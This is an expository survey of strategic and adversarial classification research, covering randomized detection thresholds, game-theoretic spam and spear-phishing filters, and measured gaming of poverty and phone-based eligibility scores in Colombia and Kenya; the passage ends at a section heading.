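*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) models a defender and an attacker who each choose a threshold, represented as a point on the ROC curve. The attacker launches the strongest attack that would escape the threshold they chose. If the defender's threshold is stricter, the attacker incurs a penalty and gains nothing. Otherwise the attacker receives a reward that grows with the strength of the attack. For example, someone guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second, while the network's operator decides how many attempts justify an inspection. Because the attacker gains nothing from a detected attack, the model also suits filters that block attacks before they do harm.

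They tested random thresholds on ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system, assuming that half of the attackers adapt and half don't. They compared the results with the best fixed threshold for a defender who already allows for adaptation. Across 34 curves, random thresholds reduced the defender's expected loss by 15% on average if the defender committed to the odds first, and by 9% if both sides moved at once. Randomizing between just two thresholds still reduced the loss substantially. The loss fell because attackers weakened their attacks, in one case by more than half.

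The false alarms in that case would be hard to accept, though. On 13.5% of occasions, the defender used a threshold with an FPR of almost 80%, which alone adds nearly 11 percentage points to the average FPR. An operator with a 1% FPR cap could not use this strategy, however low its expected cost is under the assumed prices.

Lisý and colleagues also correct a habit from ordinary ROC analysis. If a curve has a dent, an analyst can choose at random between the thresholds on either side and get a higher average TPR at the same FPR. Only that average matters when the set of attacks is fixed, but an adaptive attacker designs an attack to stay just below one of the two thresholds. That attack may do far more or less damage than one designed for the point between them.

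### Several kinds of attacker

The app store in the example knows exactly what attackers want. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) relaxes this assumption by allowing several types of attacker. The defender knows what each type would gain from every attack, detected or not, but doesn't know which type it faces. These gains can depend on the attack in any way, so the model covers attackers who lose their reward when caught.

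The solution needs only one number for each type: G, the most that the defender will let that type earn on average. The probability of detection that holds a type to G is

(gain if undetected − G) / (gain if undetected − gain if detected)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The defender calculates this for every type and uses the largest. It then draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each case and flags the case if its probability of detection is at least that number. In the app store, G = 1 gives back the probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

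A second type of malicious developer can easily replace a banned account and so loses only 2 from a ban. Limiting this type's earnings to 1 as well requires detection probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, which doubles the FPR to 20%. Letting the second type earn 1.5 requires probabilities of only 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which gives an FPR of 12.5%. The better choice depends on how common the second type is.

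The training method uses labelled harmless cases to estimate false alarms, but it uses labelled harmful cases only to count how common each type of attacker is. It ignores how those attackers behaved in the past because the formula already assumes that they will respond to the new rule. A threshold fitted in the ordinary way depends heavily on that past behaviour.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 European card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replace the actual fraudsters with idealized ones who choose the amount of each transaction, keep it if undetected and get nothing if caught. If blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank 0.6% of its value, the bank flags about 90% of €700 transactions. If it costs 7.4%, the bank flags about 10%. By the formula above, the first rule limits a fraudster to about €70 per attempt and the second to about €630.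 The first rule would be intolerable in practice because it also blocks about 90% of legitimate €700 purchases, but the example uses the amount as its only feature and is meant to show the shape of the solution.

### What attackers can learn

All of this requires the defender to know roughly what attackers gain and lose. Suppose malicious developers lose 2 from a ban, but the store believes they lose 4. Under the store's odds, the three kinds of app yield 1, 1.5 and 2, so every attacker publishes high-reward apps and earns 2. Always flagging high-reward apps would have limited attackers to the same payoff with the same FPR, so the store gains nothing from the lottery. Modelling several types of attacker helps if one of them has the true payoffs. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* proposes inferring attackers' preferences from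 data and then optimising random decisions against them. The data will probably over-represent attackers the defender caught.

An attacker could also submit many apps to average out the randomness and learn the odds of each threshold. But the store could publish these odds anyway, because they already minimise its worst-case loss.

Attackers gain if they learn the outcome of the draw. If the store drew one threshold each morning and they discovered it, they would publish high-reward apps on the half of days when it flags nothing, medium ones on a quarter of days and low ones on the rest. Their average payoff would be 2.25, which is worse for the store than always flagging high-reward apps. Drawing a new threshold for each app avoids this. Resubmitting a flagged app then brings no special advantage as long as each detection lowers the attacker's payoff by 4, because every attempt has an average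 payoff of 1. If new accounts are free, the attacker can keep trying until a high-reward app gets through, which takes two attempts on average.

### Treating like cases unlike

Under the random rule, two harmless developers with identical apps can get different decisions. Compared with the second rule in the table, the random rule lowers a harmless app's chance of a flag from 100% to 50% if it looks high-reward, and raises it from zero to 25% if it looks medium. For an app store that follows a flag with a human review, a random flag may be no worse than a random customs check. The random rule is harder to defend for loans or university places. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, point out that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

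Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, acknowledge that regulation may rule out random decisions but suggest that such rules may need rethinking. They observe that the best random classifier is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because a fixed classifier is a special case of a random one. They also argue that the random one is strictly more accurate if the best fixed classifiers make some errors and two of them can't be gamed with the same response. For example, one might rely on an applicant's bank balance and the other on employment history, so fooling both takes more effort. The proof assumes that people respond to a classifier in the way that causes it the most errors. This fits fraudsters but not qualified applicants, whose efforts to win approval can make the decision more accurate.

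Braverman and Garg also object that random rules can be unstable. Their random rules raise the chance of approval so gradually that nobody finds it worthwhile to change their features. But once everybody reports honestly, the institution can improve accuracy by dropping the lottery and applying the best fixed rule to the honest data. It therefore has to commit to the lottery in advance, as the arms inspector had to commit to inspecting. The app store's lottery is less fragile because attackers imitate harmless developers, so the store would gain nothing by dropping it. Braverman and Garg suggest applying a fixed rule to noisier information instead. An institution may find it easier to limit the information it receives than to ignore information it already has, and in some of their examples this approach improves both accuracy and fairness between groups.

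### Keeping the rule secret

If a defender draws its threshold at random and publishes the odds, the only secret is which threshold was drawn. Many institutions instead use a fixed rule and do not disclose it. Keeping the rule secret can help against attackers for a while. In one of Dritsoula and colleagues' simulations, a network defender gains by secretly adding a second feature, the share of a user's connection attempts that fail, to its classifier. Most of the gain disappears once attackers learn of the feature and adapt.

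Keeping a classification rule secret can backfire when the rule is applied to ordinary people, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper studies a firm, such as a lender, that expects applicants to game its rule and sets a stricter threshold to compensate. Applicants who can't see the rule guess it from the outcomes of people they know. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when applicants guess minus its error rate when it publishes the rule.

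A small mistake in guessing the threshold can have a very large effect. Suppose that applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that those above 0 deserve a loan, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 2. The firm sets its threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, exactly the deserving applicants reach it and the firm makes no errors. Now suppose the firm keeps it secret and everyone believes it is 1.9. Only about 0.6% of the original scores lie between 1.9 and 2, but people who need to raise their scores stop at 1.9, so the firm rejects every deserving applicant who started below 2, or about 48% of the population. If everyone believes the threshold is 2.1, those who start between 0 and 0.1 think it is out of reach and give up, and the error rate is about 4%.

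Applicants who left a margin for safety would do better than this. Still, in a simulation with the same set-up, Ghalme and colleagues found a price of opacity of about 30 percentage points even when each applicant had seen roughly 100 decisions. With real loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated responses to the rule, it was about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. The secret rule rejected about half of the least-informed qualified applicants whom a published rule would have approved, so people with few connections on the site suffered most. The price of opacity can also be negative, as in one simulated population where people's wrong guesses happened to correct some of the firm's own errors.

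*Strategic Classification in the Dark* compares one secret rule with one public rule, but later theoretical work on rules that change over time also finds that secrecy can lead to more mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules. In some settings, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, which is a factor of about ten at γ = 0.9.

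An institution dealing with ordinary applicants may do better to reveal even its random draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) considers an institution that picks a classifier at random for each applicant. Its mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants if it hides the pick, but can grow more slowly if it reveals the pick before the applicant responds. The advice was the opposite for the app store, where a leaked draw raised the attacker's payoff from 1 to 2.25. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) attributes the difference to the partly shared interests of institution and applicant. A lender wants qualified applicants to get approved, so it benefits from telling them how, whereas a store gains nothing by helping a malicious developer.

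An app store screens both attackers and honest developers, and most honest developers flagged by mistake would gladly change their apps to avoid it. Publishing what counts as suspicious and the odds of a flag would help them do that. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, this information would be of no use to attackers as long as the threshold drawn for each app stayed secret.

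## Spam: training the filter against the spammer's reply

In the app store game, the store knew in advance what each kind of app would earn an attacker. A spam filter scores the words of an email, and a spammer can rewrite them in countless ways that affect the score differently. Yet researchers generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem, as Fawcett (2004) observed in *“In vivo” spam filtering*. The alternative is to predict how spammers will rewrite their emails and train the filter on the rewritten versions.

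### The cheapest disguise

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues began with naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a number, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in harmless mail. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in an email and flags it if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the set of edits that brings the total below the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than that effort. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but rounding the numbers makes a good approximation quick to find.

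Suppose an email scores 5 points above the threshold, and the spammer can add four harmless words that would lower the score by 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. The disguise that needs the fewest words adds the first two and leaves the email 0.5 below the threshold.

For each incoming email, Dalvi and colleagues' filter looks for every original that a spammer would have turned into that email, and adds up how common those originals are in spam. If each of the two added words appears in 1% of spam, each version without one of them is 99 times as common in spam as the disguised email, and the version without either is 9,801 times as common. Including the disguised email itself, the total is 1 + 99 + 99 + 9,801 = 10,000 times the old estimate. This raises the score by ln(10,000), or about 9.2, which puts the email 8.7 points above the threshold.

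They tested this on 2,412 harmless emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails, and weighted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a miss. When the spam was not disguised, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails.

| Spammer's edits | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

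Adding words cut the TPR from 80% to zero, and the adapted filter brought it back to 81%. False alarms fell from two to none in the first two rows and from two to one in the third. The adapted filter is built on the assumption that a sensible spammer would not send an email undisguised if an easy disguise was available, so it clears some harmless emails that the ordinary filter flagged.

The recovery depends on the spammer making exactly the predicted edits. In the example above, a spammer who adds all four words brings the email to 3.5 below the threshold. If no other word in the email lowers the score by more than 3, removing any one word still leaves it below. The filter therefore finds no original that needed this disguise and lets the email through. The two extra words use 2 of the spammer's budget of 20. Dritsoula and colleagues make the related criticism that each side in this model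 adapts only once.

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds, in each of which the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's decisions. The adapted filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Once spammers had added a harmless word often enough, it started to look like spam, so they dropped it until it looked harmless again.

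### Two losses, one optimisation

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the spammer see the finished filter before responding. The filter's operator, whom they call the learner, leads by choosing a list of word weights w. All senders, honest or not, form a single follower who may alter every email. If x is an email's list of features and x′ the list after editing, the filter's score is w·x′, and a positive score means spam. The learner wants to minimise

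learner's loss = Σ cᵢ × ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2) × ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the true label of email i, ℓ is the penalty for scoring it wrongly, and cᵢ is its importance. The last term discourages large weights. The sender wants to minimise

sender's loss = Σ dᵢ × m(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (r/2n) × Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where m is the sender's loss from a high score, dᵢ is the email's importance to the sender, n is the number of emails and r is the price of editing. The price grows with the square of the distance between the original and the edited email, so small edits cost little and large ones cost a lot.

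This is a two-level problem, because the learner minimises the first loss subject to the sender having minimised the second. Such problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify it by letting an edited email be any point in the space of features, even one with half a word in it, and by requiring m to be smooth and convex. The sender's best edit then moves each email straight along w, because that direction lowers the score most for a given amount of editing. Setting the derivative of the sender's loss to zero gives

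x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n × dᵢ/r) × m′

where m′ is the slope of m at the score after editing. The whole response comes down to one number per email. The learner replaces each score w·xᵢ with w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², adds the equation for τᵢ as a constraint, and solves an ordinary one-level problem. Standard software finds a local optimum, though not necessarily the best one overall.

The predicted edits depend on the choice of m, the sender's loss. Suppose ‖w‖² = 4, r = 1 and dᵢ = 1/n. If the loss equals the score, every email's score drops by 4 points, whether the email is spam or harmless. If the loss is log(1 + e^score), which flattens out once the score is safely low, a spam email's score drops from 3 to about 0.5, while a harmless email's drops only from −3 to about −3.2. The second loss is more realistic because most honest senders never think about the filter. At one setting of r, the model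 predicted that the sender would add 14.6 words to the average spam email and delete 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for a harmless email. When the penalty for editing was 16 times as large, the figures for spam fell by half and harmless emails stayed as they were.

In the linear version, let κ be the drop in score that the learner expects from the spammer's edits. With the penalty of a support vector machine (SVM, a standard classifier), training pushes unedited spam toward scores above κ + 1 and harmless mail toward scores below κ − 1, while the filter's threshold stays at 0. This leaves room for the expected drop.

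Brückner and Scheffer sorted four email collections by date. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 harmless emails drawn from the oldest 4,000, repeated this 20 times, and tested on the later mail in 20 successive batches, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. They compared F-measures (the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct) and counted only statistically significant differences. The results below are for the logistic version of their filter.

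| Compared with | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Filter that assumes the sender wants to do maximum harm | 48 | 9 |
| SVM trained to withstand rescaled features | 30 | 18 |
| Linear version | 23 | 10 |
| Nash version | 16 | 14 |

Training the filter to anticipate the spammer's response clearly helped, and assuming a realistic spammer worked better than assuming a purely destructive one. It made hardly any difference whether the filter moved first or both sides moved at the same time. The advantage of anticipating a response shrank as the training set grew, and it was slight on a collection that covered only about three months.

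But the test emails came from archives, and the spammers who wrote them had never seen these filters. Their emails changed over the years because of fashion, new products and other people's filters. The experiment is good evidence that training against an imagined spammer helps a filter stay accurate for longer. It doesn't measure what happens when a real spammer responds to that filter.

### How far to move the threshold

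In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) find that for some costs of gaming, the best response is just a stricter threshold on the right score. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy many books and leave them unread.

In the model, the institution publishes a rule, and everyone then decides whether to change their features. Rejection is worth −1 and acceptance +1, so people who would be rejected will change if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The cost is separable, which in the simplest case means every state y has a price g(y), and moving from x to y costs g(y) − g(x), or nothing if g(y) is lower. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. For spam, g is high for messages of little use to a spammer, such as one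 without the link to malware.

To prove this, let s be the lowest value of g among the states that an arbitrary rule accepts. Anyone whose own g is above s − 2 would move to that state if they needed to, and nobody else would move to any accepted state. The final decisions therefore depend only on s, and the institution loses nothing by switching to the rule "accept if g is at least s". It chooses s by finding the threshold on g that best separates the unaltered cases and adding 2.

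The 2 comes from the choice of units. In general,

shift = (value of acceptance) / (cost of moving the score by one point)

For the bell curves from earlier sections, suppose delivery is worth just enough to a sender to justify taking one point off an email's score. Every sender will then take off up to one point if that gets the email delivered, so an operator who wanted a threshold of 2.33 should publish 1.33, which keeps the original 1% FPR and 75% TPR. A sender whose email scores 2.1 edits it down to 1.33 and gets through, while a sender whose email scores 2.5 would have to take off 1.17 points and gives up. If delivery were worth twice as much, the operator would publish 0.33.

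This assumes that the operator already scores emails by the cost of faking them. A feature that senders can change at no cost gets no weight, however well it predicted spam in the old data, and the labels are used only to set the threshold. This simple solution no longer applies when the cost function is not separable. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is then NP-hard in general. Brückner and Scheffer's squared-distance cost is not separable.

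They tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They used 15 features and guessed how hard each would be for a sender to change. Removing a link, removing a phone number and gaining followers each got a coefficient of 1, while adding words or capital letters got 0.1. They then simulated senders adapting to the filter, deliberately using different coefficients from the ones the filter assumed. The filter outperformed an ordinary SVM even when senders gamed it only slightly, and mixing the SVM's own weights into the cost score often improved the results further.

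Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, keep this model of the users but, more like Brückner and Scheffer, train the classifier on the features that users would present after responding to it. In the model, users either change their features just enough to get the result they want or don't change them at all. Ordinary training methods can't handle such an abrupt choice, so Levanon and Rosenfeld replace it with a smooth approximation. They too compute the responses from a model, whereas researchers who study poverty scores have measured how real people respond to a rule.

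### Honest senders who cannot move

The threshold shift preserves accuracy only because honest senders edit their emails too. In the bell-curve example, about 8% of harmless emails have scores between 1.33 and 2.33. Their senders must now edit them to get them delivered, and on average they give up about 36% of what delivery is worth to them. Hardt and colleagues' objective counts only correct decisions, so it leaves out this effort.

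Some honest senders can't edit their emails to avoid the filter. A small charity may not know why its newsletter is being blocked, and a bank has to mention passwords and accounts. In the next table, 100 of 10,000 emails are harmful, and a miss counts 8.3 times as much as a false alarm, as in the first section. Every spammer can lower an email's spam score by one point.

| Honest senders who can edit | Loss at 2.33 | Loss at 1.33 | FPR at 1.33 |
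|---|---|---|---|
| All | 525 | 307 | 1% |
| Half | 573 | 715 | 5% |
| None | 620 | 1,123 | 9% |

The stricter threshold is better only if at least about 70% of honest senders can adapt to it. Below that, the operator is better off keeping the current threshold and accepting the missed spam. The bottom row is probably the most realistic for email, and an advantage of Brückner and Scheffer's logistic version is that its honest senders barely adapt.

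Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest adding a penalty for the burden on users to the training objective, and find that a small loss of accuracy can bring a large social benefit. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) allows the cost of changing to differ between groups. If each group's costs are separable and meet a further condition, the institution can still find a near-optimal rule by searching a limited family of classifiers. But no single shift in the threshold suits everyone, because one that just offsets gaming by the group that changes easily is too strict for the group that doesn't.

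### When the attacker chooses the victim

Spear phishing is malicious email aimed at particular people, and here attackers can respond to a filter without changing a word, by writing to somebody else. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, take the classifier as given and let an organisation set a separate threshold for each user. Let f be a user's miss rate, L the damage from targeted emails if the filter lets them through, N the damage from ordinary malicious email and C the loss from blocking harmless email. Then

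loss = Σ (f × L) over targeted users + Σ (f × N + FPR × C) over all users

The attacker sees the thresholds and targets the users with the highest f × L, up to some maximum number of targets.

In this example, a director has L = 9 and a clerk has L = 4. Both have N = 1 and C = 10, the classifier's scores follow the usual bell curves, and the attacker can target either the director or the clerk, but not both.

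| How the company sets thresholds | Director's miss rate | Clerk's miss rate | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each as if never targeted | 23% | 23% | Director | 2.78 |
| Director as the target, clerk as safe | 7% | 23% | Clerk | 2.01 |
| Best single threshold for both | 10% | 10% | Director | 1.96 |
| Each as if certain to be targeted | 7% | 10% | Director | 1.86 |
| Jointly | 8% | 17% | Either | 1.72 |

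A sensible security team might choose the thresholds in the second row from last year's records, in which every attack went to the director. Each threshold is right for the attacks that user has seen. But the clerk is now the easier target, so the attacker switches to the clerk, and if the team retunes for that, the attacker switches back. Setting both thresholds as if each user were certain to be attacked stops the switching but blocks too much of the clerk's harmless mail. The joint solution relaxes both thresholds until f × L is about 0.69 for each user, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either.

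Laszka and colleagues prove that the best solution for many users keeps the individually best thresholds for two groups: users so valuable that the attacker will target them anyway, and users so unattractive that the attacker never will. All other users have the same f × L, which the organisation can find by searching over a single number.

In simulations with 31 invented users and filters trained on two public email collections, the joint thresholds led to lower losses than two versions of a uniform threshold, no matter how many users the attacker could target. Laszka and colleagues did not test separately tuned thresholds, so the argument against those is only theoretical.

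*Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) models independent, self-interested users who choose their own thresholds. When the users and the attacker all move at the same time, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it is also the best outcome for the users as a group. In the example, the director and the clerk would each choose the joint threshold if they expected about 78% of attacks to go to the director and 22% to the clerk. Separate tuning can therefore work if everyone correctly anticipates where the attacks will go, but it fails when each user treats past attacks as fixed.

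Real attackers can change the target and the message together. Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, study an attacker who chooses both where to release malicious content on a network and how to word it, within a limit on how much the wording can change. They let the detectors differ between accounts and report large improvements over using the same detector for every account. But the exact problem is intractable, so they use a heuristic that starts by assuming the defender knows where the attack will begin.

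### When the model of the spammer is wrong

All these methods need an estimate of how much the attacker loses by editing a message, which an operator can rarely observe. Hardt and colleagues call their coefficients "rather arbitrary". Brückner and Scheffer tuned their models' settings by cross-validation on the training emails, which contained no response to the new filter and so provided little evidence of that loss.

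Suppose an operator publishes a threshold of 1.33 because it expects senders to lower their scores by one point. If editing takes half as much effort as the operator assumed, they lower their scores by two points, and the TPR falls from 75% to 37%. If editing takes twice as much effort, they lower their scores by only half a point. The TPR then rises to 88%, but the FPR rises from 1% to 3.4%, even if every honest sender edits as much as the spammers do.

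Levanon and Rosenfeld propose training against the worst case in a range of plausible costs. In this example, if the true cost could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, their approach lowers the threshold only from 1.33 to about 1.23. This reduces the largest possible loss from about 525 to about 497, a small gain compared with knowing the cost exactly, which would reduce the loss to 307.

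A new kind of edit causes the same trouble by making it easy to do something the model treated as hard. For example, a filter may rely on spammers needing to include a link, and lose that protection once they find another way to get readers to the site. Ordinary retraining eventually picks up the new pattern but prompts spammers to find another, a problem lenders also face when they recalibrate credit scores. For this reason, Dalvi and colleagues expected people to remain involved, and suggested extending their framework so that an operator could add new features at each round.

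## Poverty scores in Colombia and Kenya: people who learn the rule

Training a spam filter to anticipate the spammer's response requires guessing how much effort each edit takes. In Colombia and Kenya, economists have measured how people respond when a score decides who gets money. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studies millions of Colombian welfare scores from before and after local officials learned the formula. In Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid smartphone users according to rules applied to their phone use. They first described the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and published revised estimates in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

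### An excess of scores just below 47

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a register called the Census of the Poor. A formula scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a weighted average of its answers about utilities, housing, demographics (including income) and education. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 for a wider range of programmes. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the scoring software, but municipal staff ran the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet.

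Camacho and Conover look for manipulation in the scores of about 18 million urban residents. Without manipulation, about as many families should score just above the cut-off of 47 as just below it, because there is no reason for real poverty to change abruptly at an administrative threshold. They fit a line to the distribution of scores on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. A large gap means an excess of cases on the eligible side, which economists call bunching.

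From 1994 to 1997 the gap was between 0.02 and 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. (These are apparently percentage points of the year's interviews per point of score. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point would hold about 1% of interviews.)

Camacho and Conover check several innocent explanations for the excess of scores at the cut-off. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the distribution of their scores has no jump at 47. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but when the same formula is applied to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on benefits, the distribution of scores is smooth at the cut-off. Interviewing poorer neighbourhoods later would shift the whole distribution down without creating a sharp break at 47.

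The timing suggests that learning the formula mattered, but every municipality received it at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Municipal staff already had the software and could presumably have found answers that produced low scores by trial and error, but the pamphlet made this unnecessary. Around the same time, residents were also learning that an interview alone did not make them eligible, which gave politicians a new reason to offer low scores.

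### Who changed the scores

Most of the evidence suggests that local officials did the cheating. The recorded score usually matches the one the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever cheated usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. In total, Camacho and Conover flag about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others from the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents in the 1993 household survey.

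The manipulation was probably meant to win votes. In the six months before mayoral elections, the excess below 47 was larger where the previous election had been close, and Camacho and Conover find no such relationship at other times. This result is based on only 132 observations. Before 1998, when many residents thought an interview was enough, politicians scheduled more interviews before elections instead. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover call the timing of interviews strategic and the later manipulation of scores corrupt.

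Households may have cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of families hiding assets, or borrowing and lending children. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

By a rough calculation, three million Colombians had their scores changed, a number equal to about a third of the people who should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. If half of the 18 million people belonged above the cut-off, as the 1993 survey suggests, roughly one in three of that half passed a screen that should have excluded them. Some may still have needed help, since people with a score of 47 lived on an average of about $49 a month each, adjusted for local prices.

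An operator who checks only for bunching at the cut-off will catch people who do the minimum needed to pass but miss those who do more than they need to. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 are far below the cut-off of 47, and an official who gave everyone that score would create no excess of scores just below 47.

Colombia began a second census in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulated the new census too.

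### Putting a price on each behaviour

The Colombian data show that people responded to the rule, but not how much effort it took them. Björkegren and colleagues set out to measure that effort with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers, and recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery levels. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

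In some weeks, participants received a payment that did not depend on how they used their phones, so their behaviour in those weeks was natural. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen rate for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Because the rates were random, differences in behaviour between people on different rates could be attributed to the payment.

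The model assumes that the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. Someone who receives b cents per action and makes d extra actions gains

b × d − (c/2) × d²

where c is the cost parameter for that behaviour. The gain is greatest at d = b/c, so dividing the rate by the average change it produces gives an estimate of c. In the simplest regression, each extra cent per text produced about 25 more texts a week, which implies a c of 0.04. The full model, which also allows for differences between people, gives 0.035. The regression estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 16 texts, but the ranking of behaviours makes sense.

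| Behaviour | Cost parameter c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Second of average evening call length | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found this about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This uneven gaming makes it harder to tell people who deserve a high score from people who are good at getting one.

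Björkegren and colleagues fit the robust rule to people's predicted responses, much as the spam filters were trained on predicted edits. They choose the weights that would give the smallest error if each person in the training data responded as the measured costs predict.

A small example shows why this usually means putting less weight on behaviour that is easy to change. Suppose a behaviour matches the target perfectly in the old data, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Half the population can't change the behaviour, and the other half raise it by twice the weight w that the rule puts on it. Once the operator has subtracted the average rise in scores, the mean squared error is

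(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the information lost by using a weight below 1, and the second is the noise from uneven gaming. A weight of 1 has no error on the old data but an error of 1 in use, the same as ignoring the behaviour. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. If the weight were refitted on each new round of gamed data, it would eventually settle at 0.68, with a higher error of 0.32, because each refit treats the current gaming as fixed.

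The rules in Kenya changed in a similar way. The standard rule for predicting income rewarded people for making calls and receiving texts, and penalised them for sending texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three quarters. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

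In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. The standard rules came from LASSO, a common regression method that drops weak predictors. The next table gives the root mean squared error for all targets combined, which measures the gap in dollars between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

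| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, no reward for changing | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, as predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, as measured | 4.64 | 4.13 |

An operator who looked only at the old data would choose the standard rule. Disclosure raised that rule's error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule (about 8% in the 2020 version). The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021). The difference between the hidden rules is small and could be due to chance.

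Participants who couldn't see the rule were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who could see it. In both groups, most individual estimates were too noisy to be statistically significant.

The robust rule's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers favoured targets for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. They also chose by hand how much variation in gaming ability the robust rule should allow for, and that choice produces much of the correction. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was well within the noise. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been about as accurate.

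The model also predicted that disclosing the standard rule would roughly double its error, but the error rose by only about a quarter. An operator who trusted such a forecast might drop useful features to prevent gaming that would not happen.

Less precise estimates of effort can still help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours, and their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured effort. In simulations, a rule based on these answers still achieved about 80% of the robust rule's improvement for income, but made no difference for intelligence.

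### Gaming and real change

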